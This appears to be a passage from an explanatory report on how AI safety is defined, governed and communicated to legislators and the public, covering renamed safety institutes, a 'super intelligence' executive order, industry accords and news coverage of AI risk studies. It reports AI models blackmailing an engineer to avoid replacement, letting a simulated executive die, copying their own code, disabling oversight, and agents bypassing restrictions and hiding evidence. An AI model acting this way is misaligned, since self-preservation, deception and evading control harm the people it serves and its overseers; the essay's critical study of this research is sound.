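The network's advice on non-specialists is the closest it has come to addressing communication. UK AISI says evaluators should make their conclusions clear to policymakers while keeping the technical detail in the report. The members also agreed that anyone who uses test results to support a claim about the real world should state the justification and the uncertainty. The Seoul press release would not have met a similar standard, because it left out the words that expressed uncertainty.

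The members left five questions open, including what to test when time and money run short, how much of a method to publish when the details could help someone misuse a model, and how flexible a standard report template should be. They agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems, with their filters and software tools, as well as the underlying models, but they didn't agree on how.

They also disagreed on whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. If an AI model scores 80% on a set of chemistry questions, the tester knows only that it is good at chemistry. To judge whether the score is worrying, the tester needs a risk model that links those questions to a step in making a weapon. Some attendees pointed out that many evaluations don't measure risk. The governments had never defined AI safety, so the technical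 staff had no agreed definition to work from when they had to decide what a test should measure.

In 2026 the network completed its first best-practice document, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to choose a benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks), make results comparable, bring out a model's full ability, keep records and find errors. It builds on a guide from NIST, the US standards agency.

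Three members also published their own answers to open questions. France's institute advised testers with limited resources to first ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible but withholding material such as data on biological weapons and techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. Singapore's institute described how to build realistic tests for complete systems.

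All this is useful but narrow. The members have agreed on how to measure some things, but have not said what result should stop a company from releasing a model. That is close to what the leaders signed in Seoul, a step toward scientific understanding of aspects of AI safety, but well short of the common understanding that the UK announced.

### How "safety" left the names

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The names of the international summits changed too, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in 2023 to the AI Action Summit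 in Paris in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026.

In December 2025 the network changed its name too, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK said the new name reflected "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of evaluation to keep pace with the technology. The UK government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), uses the word "safety" only in the network's old name and doesn't use "risk" at all. In the release, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of trust, and the government called public trust vital to getting people to use AI.

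The new names are arguably more accurate. No institute has the budget for everything that "AI safety" can cover, and people can tell roughly what to expect from the name "security institute". "Measurement, Evaluation and Science" describes what the network's members do when they meet, without suggesting that they certify products as safe, which the network has no power to do.

The timing suggests a political retreat. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain renamed its institute three days later. When the US institute changed its name, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The network's stated purpose in 2024 was to understand the risks of advanced AI and "minimize harm", but its 2025 announcement was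 about measuring what AI can do and helping people trust it.

Britain's AI Security Institute kept studying the dangers of AI after it was renamed, so the renaming was not a full retreat. In July 2025 it launched an international fund for alignment research, and it continued to test whether models could evade human control. The new name is in one respect less accurate than the old one, because "security" suggests protection against attackers, and a misaligned system can do harm without an attacker. However, the institute did announce that it was dropping bias from its remit.

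The US center changed more. It kept testing for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, but it also began assessing foreign competitors. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that compared the security, performance and cost of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with those of American models, which made it partly safety research and partly a report on a rival. The network still worked mainly on testing methods after it was renamed, and its 2026 guidance fits easily within its 2024 mission statement.

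Canada and Singapore still call their institutes AI safety institutes. It seems that most of the technical work continued, while governments became less willing to tell the public that its purpose was to prevent harm. The evidence can't show what the renamed institutes would have done with their old names, different ministers or bigger budgets. But it is now harder for citizens to find out which part of the British or American government works on AI safety.

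### "Super Intelligence"

President Donald Trump went further and replaced the technology's name. On 22 September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States should say "super intelligence", because the word "artificial" made it "sound fake", according to the government-technology news site MeriTalk. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". Of more than 50,000 votes, 65% went to "super intelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

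A week after the speech, on 29 September, he signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It instructs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Agencies do not have to rewrite old regulations, contracts or grants. Statutes still use the term "artificial intelligence" because only Congress can amend them.

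In the full text of the order, which appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, Trump justifies the new name by writing that the most advanced systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". But the order's definition covers every system that federal law already counts as artificial intelligence, which would seem to include email spam filters. Mondaq's legal analysis, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026), summarises that law as covering any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set.

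Researchers, by contrast, reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability, and some members of Congress use the word similarly. Days before Trump signed the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban artificial superintelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that the House bill defines it as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. A ban that used the president's definition would also cover spam filters.

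The confusion also makes ordinary sentences ambiguous. "Superintelligence does not exist yet" is true in the research sense but false in the federal one. When a safety researcher says "Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence," it is a serious warning, but it sounds absurd to someone who has just used super intelligence to look up how to renew a passport. Pollsters who ask about superintelligence can no longer be sure which meaning people have in mind.

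Hindustan Times reports that the change was meant to improve public opinion of AI when many Americans blamed it for higher electricity prices and lost jobs. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71% of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI. Changing the name is a form of framing, which means presenting the same thing so that some aspects stand out. The new name draws attention to what AI can do and away from what people dislike about it. It may not work as intended, because researchers who fear a catastrophe have for years used almost the same word for the systems they fear most. People who have heard their warnings could find a government that announces an era of super intelligence more alarming than one that talks about AI.

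Agencies have complied quickly. NIST updated *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page about its work on AI, the day after the order, and the page now describes the agency's "super intelligence efforts". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (2026) describes NASA's internal plan for the change, which Space.com obtained. NASA is updating its publications, job titles and computer systems in four phases, and it expects at least one of the technical changes to disrupt existing software. The order also tells agencies not to acknowledge the old terms, so the plan has no transitional wording. As a result, a NASA document about a Mars rover may mention "super intelligence" without indicating that the software is the same as last year's.

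On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, according to *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes the department's release. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate.

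The government may still adopt a definition closer to what the order says about advanced systems. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose one for Congress to enact and to say whether it should replace the legal definition of AI. No proposal appears to have become public by the start of December, but Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because the order required him to submit the proposal to the president and didn't require him to publish it.

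The choice could matter a good deal because, as Mondaq notes, federal contracts, grants and reporting rules rely on the existing definition. If Congress limited the definition to the most capable systems, rules that now cover ordinary software might no longer do so. A broader definition could bring more companies under federal rules. Until Congress acts, the order changes the name but not the legal scope.

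On the day of the deadline, Trump tried to extend the term to private companies. He criticised a Fox News presenter for saying "artificial intelligence" and announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, would soon make "super intelligence" mandatory. The SEC gave no immediate details. According to the Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), a binding rule would probably require a formal process, including a cost-benefit analysis, and could face a challenge under the constitutional protection of free speech.

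The term has had little success outside the executive branch. Hindustan Times' *'Accuracy in language'* (2026) reports that it has failed to find acceptance, although Trump wrote in October that the White House considered anyone who used the old term "THE ENEMY". One exception is Elon Musk, who agreed to rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI when asked about it, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties in Congress founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. Its name includes "AI" and "safety", both of which the administration had dropped.

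### The White House accord and the talks with China

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, have an independent outsider assess it, and appoint a board committee to oversee the arrangement.

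The body of the accord mostly uses the field's vocabulary, despite its title. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories' promise to monitor "the capabilities and alignment" of "frontier models" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also promise to make sure that models don't break into computer systems in unintended ways, as OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face that July, and to meet to agree on standards that "improve the safety of their systems". The administration had removed "safety" from the name of its institute, but the president still signed a document that used the word about a specific subject.

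The companies define the aim as technology that "behaves as intended". This is close to the definition of alignment, which is only part of safety. The quoted parts contain little about lost jobs or teenagers who depend on a chatbot for company.

The accord is worded more firmly than the Seoul statement. The companies write that they "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. But the accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding", as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Business Standard's *US AI accord* (2026), the accord sets no common method of testing and appoints no common auditor. Two companies could therefore hire different auditors,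 apply different tests, and both announce that they had passed.

The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later. If the companies publish what their auditors find, the accord could give outsiders far more information than any of the international declarations has. Otherwise, the public will have to rely on the companies' own claims.

The same month, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that their governments would hold regular talks about AI and set up a channel for handling AI incidents. In its announcement on 25 September, the US called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and presented the name as one both sides had accepted. China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day, but also said it valued Washington's use of the new term.

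Under the current US definition, the two names mean the same thing, and officials can discuss an incident without choosing between them. Leaving that choice open would be harder in an agreement to limit the technology. Before the two governments could promise not to build "super intelligence", they would have to decide whether they meant a hypothetical system that outperforms humanity or every AI product now on sale.

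## How legislators learn about AI safety

A legislator voting on an AI safety bill has to know which systems it would cover and what harm it would prevent, whereas diplomats can sign a declaration that leaves "AI safety" undefined. Few legislators have staff who can find this out for them. A British MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom mostly handle constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025). García Martínez is a policy adviser at ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. With so little help, legislators rely for information on people who have their own reasons for providing it.

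### Who informs legislators, and why

Technology companies know the most about their own systems and can afford to keep visiting legislators. Several MPs and their staff told García Martínez that tech firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI. Lobbying can win a company public contracts and lighter rules. A company can also gain from strict rules if smaller rivals would struggle to meet them, so one that asks for regulation may be acting in its own interest. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI disagreed with President Trump's resistance to more government oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

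Campaign groups usually approach legislators with a request, such as signing a statement or backing an amendment, and they need successes to show their supporters. They also prompt some of the letters legislators get from constituents. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that ControlAI has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain, and gives them tools for contacting politicians. The British subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails. An MP who receives twenty of these emails learns that some constituents care about superintelligence, but the emails may all repeat ControlAI's argument.

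Government institutes have technical staff that no MP could afford, but ministers decide what they work on. Britain, for example, removed bias from its institute's remit. Scientists who write assessments gain influence and attention for their field. Journalists want readers, and legislators treat press coverage as a sign of what the public cares about. García Martínez takes recent articles about AI risk to her meetings with parliamentarians, who often ask to keep them.

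The same claim can reach a legislator by several of these routes and seem better supported each time. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, cited that year's edition of the *International AI Safety Report* and said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". García Martínez advises campaigners to cite both the scientific report and Kyle's speech. A legislator might count them as two authorities, although Kyle was relying on the scientists. In the passage she quotes, Kyle also doesn't mention that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is.

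### The International AI Safety Report

Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley summit in 2023, and the leaders who met in Seoul the next year said they intended to use such assessments in making policy. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, chairs the report. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, run its secretariat, and the British Crown owns the copyright.

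More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, most of them from universities, think tanks and non-profits. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A fuller draft then went to nominees of governments and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. The company reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose products the report assesses. The published list of countries that nominated experts includes China but not the United States.

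The writers had the final say over which comments to accept, but they also had to satisfy advisers who disagree with each other. The senior advisers include Hinton and Russell, who fear a catastrophe, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who argues that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread gradually.

Bengio and colleagues say they aim to bring together the scientific evidence, and they make no policy recommendations. They describe an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Research can help estimate the chance of each mistake, but it can't settle which would be worse. They probably also have a diplomatic reason for not recommending policies, although they don't give one. China, India and the European Union have different policies on AI, and they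 would be less willing to nominate experts for a report that judged between their policies.

Each section ends with a passage on challenges for policymakers, which is the closest the document comes to advice. The passage on loss of control says that keeping AI out of critical systems such as power grids may sacrifice some of its benefits, while allowing it in may increase the risk if safeguards fail. This describes the choice accurately, but legislators who want to know how to vote will have to ask someone else, and lobbyists and campaigners will readily advise them.

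The writers treat uncertain evidence carefully, distinguishing what a model did in a laboratory experiment from what models do in ordinary use. For example, they report that in at least one study a model copied what it had been told was its own code to new servers. They add that current models can't reliably complete key steps of copying themselves in the real world, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computers.

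Their account of disagreement is less informative. They write that "some" experts consider human extinction plausible and "others" do not, without saying how many are in each group. A reader could take "some" to mean a few outliers or half the profession. AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers have their own problems, but they at least show that researchers who give extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power a 10% chance are not a fringe.

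### From the chapter to the summary

The report is long, and a busy legislator will probably read only the executive summary. The summary's account of loss of control differs considerably from the one in the full section.

| Subject | Full section | Executive summary |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | Some experts think human extinction is plausible | Not mentioned |
| Expert disagreement | Others think AI will never have the abilities, or that monitoring will catch the danger | Not mentioned |
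| Present systems | Early signs of the relevant abilities, but not enough for loss of control | Lack the abilities, but are improving |
| What would have to happen | A system has the ability, tends to use it, and gets the opportunity | Not mentioned |
| Evidence | Several experiments, including models that disabled simulated oversight | Models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them |

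The summary is accurate and explains why tests may miss dangerous abilities, but it leaves out the reason many people care about loss of control and the main reasons others don't. Someone who read only the summary would get the impression that loss of control is a technical problem that isn't urgent or disputed. They would have to read the full section to learn that the risk is disputed and might be extreme.

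Lack of space can't be the whole explanation, because the same summary describes a disagreement among economists. Some expect new jobs to make up for those that AI replaces, and others think widespread automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. The summary includes this dispute but leaves out the one about extinction, without explanation. The omission may have been meant to keep one alarming word from dominating the news coverage. A legislator will find both the word "extinction" and the dispute about it in a box of key points on the first page of the section on loss of control.

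Two ministers wrote forewords, and neither mentions loss of control. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, writes about trust, adoption and prosperity without using the word "risk". Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, discusses reducing severe failures, but he also ties AI safety to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data, which few safety researchers would consider part of AI safety.

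The summary also goes out of date quickly. A legislator who looked up loss of control after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would have found a reassurance about 2025 systems. In that attack, agents got around restrictions outside a laboratory simulation, though it wasn't a loss of control in the report's sense because OpenAI was able to stop it.

### The UN panel and the climate panel

In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve three-year terms and act independently of governments and companies. The panel's mandate is to record scientific consensus and disagreement while staying "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", according to its *Preliminary Report* (2026).

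The panel published that report on 1 July 2026 and sent it to all 193 member states. The report covers more social harms than Bengio and colleagues do, including damage to the environment and faulty machine translation that can affect medical diagnoses. According to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, the panel also found that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. Legislators in those countries must therefore rely heavily on assessments like this one.

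Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel, told reporters that it had included a finding only if there was broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This rule makes the findings harder to dismiss, but it is hard to combine with a mandate to record disagreement, because it tends to exclude the questions experts dispute most, such as the chance of extinction. Ressa summed up one conclusion as "control is not guaranteed". An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and one who puts it at 50% could both accept that, so a legislator can learn little from it about how worried to be.

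Bengio and colleagues deliberately avoided recommending an answer to the evidence dilemma, but politicians can add their own. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, did so at the launch when he told governments, "Do not wait."

Bengio is also the UN panel's other co-chair, so the two bodies' reports don't give legislators fully independent confirmation, even though the bodies have different members and rules. The UN panel's next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the institute Bengio founded.

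The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments much more power over the wording. Scientists write the chapters and draft a summary for policymakers. Government delegates then meet with the scientists and approve the summary line by line, by consensus. The scientists can reject changes that contradict the chapters, but they can't force delegates to keep a sentence. In Berlin in 2014, delegates removed charts that grouped countries' greenhouse gas emissions by income, because the grouping could affect who would have to pay for cuts. The charts stayed in the full report.

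A government that has approved every line of a summary can't easily claim that it misrepresents the science. No government has taken that responsibility for the summary by Bengio and colleagues, but no government could strike out a sentence either. According to its disclaimer, the report need not represent the views of the governments that support it. The writers themselves left extinction and the experts' disagreement out of the summary, so a summary can become milder without delegates bargaining over it. Line-by-line approval would also be a poor fit for AI. The IPCC completes a full assessment roughly every six years, and several generations of AI models would be replaced in that time.

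### What politicians know

García Martínez briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She estimates that 80 to 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of tools such as ChatGPT. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

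This is the campaign's own report, based on the impressions of someone who was there to persuade. García Martínez doesn't explain how she judged familiarity. Her sample includes only about 4% of MPs, and at first she looked for parliamentarians interested in AI, so the rest of Parliament may know even less.

Her examples are more useful than her percentage because they show where people's reasoning goes wrong. Some parliamentarians assumed that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers, the same mistake as the man who learned about AI from *Terminator 2*. One accepted that a company might build something dangerous but expected its board to step in. This parliamentarian may have understood the technical problem. The disagreement was about how companies behave, so a better explanation of machine learning wouldn't have resolved it.

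Because politicians are polite, García Martínez judges their support by their actions. One in three agreed to support ControlAI's campaign, which acknowledges extinction as a concern and calls for regulation of the most advanced systems. This shows that many were willing to take a public position, but not that they could explain the risk. She recommends opening a meeting with a list of famous scientists and chief executives who have warned of extinction, because they have an authority that a campaigner lacks, and a parliamentarian could agree to support the campaign because of those names alone.

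She wants them to understand more than that. She points out that politicians who back a campaign will have to defend it in their own words, and she suggests phrases they can remember, such as "AI is grown, not built". Someone could test whether this works by asking parliamentarians, a month after a briefing, how a system that nobody designed to be hostile might do harm. Her account includes no such test and no comparison with parliamentarians she didn't brief.

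ControlAI has since held many more meetings. García Martínez says in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she doubled her own total. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea Miotti reports that the group has briefed more than 200 parliamentarians and that over 110 British lawmakers recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. ControlAI also says it has briefed more than 100 members of the US Congress and their staff. Miotti credits its work with leading to a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, at which he and a colleague testified. These figures for reach and support come from ControlAI itself, which benefits when both look high.

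Surveys can reach politicians who would never agree to a briefing. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials in the United States in 2022 and 2023, and many said they felt underprepared to make decisions about AI. Like Field's questions about technical terms, these surveys record what people say about their own knowledge. They also predate today's systems, and local officials may differ from national legislators. Neither the surveys nor ControlAI's accounts measure whether national legislators can explain how AI might cause serious harm.

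Members of Congress have said publicly what worries them about AI. At a subcommittee roundtable on 16 April 2026, James Walkinshaw worried that federal workers were giving chatbots sensitive government data, and William Timmons asked whether it should be illegal to make pornographic images of real people with AI. John McGuire feared that an AI system might block American forces from using lethal force on moral grounds, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026), a news story on a colleague's website. McGuire's worry is about alignment, since he wants a system that does what its users intend, but some safety researchers would be more afraid of a weapon that never refused an order.

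### One incident, several conclusions

In September 2026 American politicians drew different conclusions from the attack on Hugging Face. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" and sent the company 16 questions to answer by 1 October, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who usually votes with the Democrats, concluded that Congress should ban superintelligence.

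Sanders announced his bill on 3 September and presented it with Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved.

Sanders began his argument with reports that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had bypassed restrictions, exchanged messages and tried to hide the evidence. He quoted some of those messages on X, including "We should obey collective." NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026) reports that he also cited a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI systems are "unpredictable and difficult to control". Sanders argued that if the companies' leaders admit they are losing control, it would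 be irresponsible to let them build anything more powerful.

Sanders made real evidence sound stronger than it is, since a system can be difficult to control without its makers losing control of it. He also said that "Scientists have been clear: AI is an existential threat to humanity", according to the press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The AI Impacts surveys show that researchers disagree widely about this. Sanders may have misjudged how far experts agree or simplified for a slogan.

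The case for a ban doesn't require experts to agree, since someone who believes there is a 10% chance of extinction could reasonably support one. Two employees of AI companies endorsed the bill for different reasons, the Los Angeles Times reports. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Scholz made a prediction, so good evidence that developers could control such systems ought to change his mind. Cerón Uribe made a judgement about which risks are acceptable, and a colleague who agreed with him about the odds could still want to go ahead because of the possible benefits.

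Legislators also had to work out what the bill would ban. The press release and the House bill define it in much the same way, as AI that exceeds human abilities in most fields or could overpower humanity. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a summary that refers to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on 3 September that the company's new model, Astra, might qualify as AGI. Under the summary's looser wording, opponents could therefore argue that the bill would ban a product OpenAI had just released.

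Donald Trump rejected any new legal limits on AI. By 14 September he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). He may still have understood the warnings. Two weeks later he signed the White House accord, in which companies promised to monitor their own models. He seems to object less to precautions than to laws that enforce them, although a voluntary accord is also easy for a president to sign.

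Some of the argument was about the meaning of "superintelligence". In the same press release, Casar complained that experts were warning about superintelligence while Trump said he wanted to encourage it. Casar meant a system too powerful for humans to control. Trump had just proposed the term as a new name for AI, so he may have meant AI in general. If they used the same definition, they would still disagree about regulation, but voters could more easily see what they disagreed about.

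Sanders planned a bipartisan briefing on the dangers of AI, and Geoffrey Hinton spoke to members of Congress at a closed briefing that month. A private meeting lets politicians ask basic questions without embarrassment, which García Martínez found they valued. But voters can't compare what Hinton said there with what members later claimed to have learned. Members who hear his public estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of catastrophe could still vote differently. One might support a ban, while another might vote against slowing American companies down for fear that China would build the technology first.

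Political interests are harder to separate from sincere beliefs. Sanders has long campaigned against the power of large corporations, and his bill would curb some of the largest. The midterm elections were weeks away, and possible presidential candidates for 2028 were hurrying to publish plans for AI. Trump had tied his presidency to American leadership in the technology. Both men therefore have a reason to favour the evidence that suits them, but a legislator would have to look at the evidence itself to know whether either is right about the risk.

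## How findings and probabilities change in news reports

Most legislators and voters never read technical reports on AI safety and rely on what journalists write about them. A journalist may have an afternoon to reduce a document of more than a hundred pages to a few hundred words, which an editor then sums up in a headline. The article or headline can leave out the conditions that produced an experiment's result, or the fact that an estimate was one person's judgement.

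### The blackmail tests

In May 2025 Anthropic released an AI model, Claude Opus 4, and published its system card, a document describing how the developer tested the model. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at an invented company. It had access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

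The model often responded by threatening to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. According to the system card, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing the old one's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system's values were different.

To test whether the model would ever use harmful means to protect itself, Anthropic let it choose only between threatening the engineer and accepting its replacement. In scenarios with more options, the model showed a "strong preference" for ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. Anthropic described extreme actions as "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models.

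The 84% is how often the model turned to blackmail in one scenario that left it almost no other choice, while "rare" describes its behaviour across Anthropic's testing as a whole, so both can be true. Someone who asks Claude to fix a spreadsheet, or tells it they are switching to a competitor, doesn't face an 84% chance of blackmail.

A month later Anthropic published a larger study to find out whether Claude was unusual. It tested 16 models, including its own and others from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Nolan (2025) reported the results for Fortune in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme version, the models could cancel an emergency alert that would have saved an executive's life, and most took actions that led to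 the executive's death. Anthropic called that set-up "extremely contrived" and said it had forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm".

### From the system card to the headline

The BBC covered the first test in *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*. Its article and Nolan's kept most of what a reader needs to interpret the result.

| Condition or finding | BBC, May 2025 | Nolan, June 2025 |
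|---|---|---|
| The company was fictional | Included | Included |
| The model had only two real options | Included | Included |
| The testers told it to consider long-term consequences | Included | Included |
| How often it chose blackmail | "Often", with no figure | Included |
| It preferred ethical means when it had them | Included | Only a remark that real settings offer more alternatives |

Both full articles make clear that the test was artificial, but the headlines are less precise. The BBC's mentions one condition, that someone tells the system it will be removed, and omits the compromising emails and the lack of alternatives. Nolan's first sentence states that most leading models turn to unethical means when their goals or existence are under threat, which sounds like a general law of machine behaviour. PC Gamer put the 84% in its headline and said further down that the figure "requires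 context". Axios' headline, *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), was closer to the evidence, because a contrived test can show that a model is able to do something without showing that it tends to.

Lack of space only partly explains misleading headlines. "AI model blackmails fictional engineer in test designed to provoke it" is exactly as long as the BBC's headline, though fewer people would probably click on it. In experiments published in 2014, Ullrich Ecker and colleagues found that misleading headlines affected what people remembered and inferred from an article even when they had read the whole article.

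An accurate figure can also mislead. Nolan wrote that DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest blackmail rate, at 79%. It was the lowest of the five models she listed, but in Anthropic's study Meta's Llama 4 Maverick blackmailed in 12% of runs and OpenAI's o3 in 9%, in versions of the scenario adapted for them. Nolan also left out Anthropic's statement that it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use, which OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Claude Blackmail Research Shows a Bigger Agentic AI Risk* includes.

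Some of the drama in news reports came from the researchers themselves. Anthropic's researchers wrote that the models "didn't stumble into misaligned behavior accidentally; they calculated it as the optimal path". Aengus Lynch, who describes himself as a safety researcher at the company, posted that "We see blackmail across all frontier models" without mentioning the scenario in that post. Health research has the same problem. Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from British universities with the original studies and the resulting news stories. When a release stretched an animal study into a claim about people, 86% of the news stories did too, compared with 10% when it didn't.

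### Does the test show anything?

In the 1960s and 1970s, several research teams raised apes and taught them sign language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, when she first saw a swan, signed "water bird". Excitement about the research faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without noticing. Nim's famous 16-sign sentence was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

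Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on AI "scheming" is repeating these mistakes. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. The critics work at Britain's AI Security Institute and say they want better evidence because they take the risks seriously. They object that researchers rely on striking anecdotes, often run no comparison that could rule out a more ordinary explanation, and haven't settled what would count as scheming. They also object to language that ascribes thoughts and wishes to a machine.

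In one much-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model.

The criticism that the evidence is anecdotal applies more to that story than to the 16-model study, in which Anthropic counted outcomes over many runs. The objection to the scenario itself is more serious. Summerfield and colleagues point out that, by Anthropic's own account, the story closed off other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model. They think it therefore tells us little about how often models would do such things in other situations. They also suspect that studies like this seem alarming largely because of their menacing plots. If researchers told a model to recommend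 one dessert but also told it that another was better, the model might waver between the two. Nobody would call that a threat to humanity, yet some experiments on whether models resist being shut down have the same structure.

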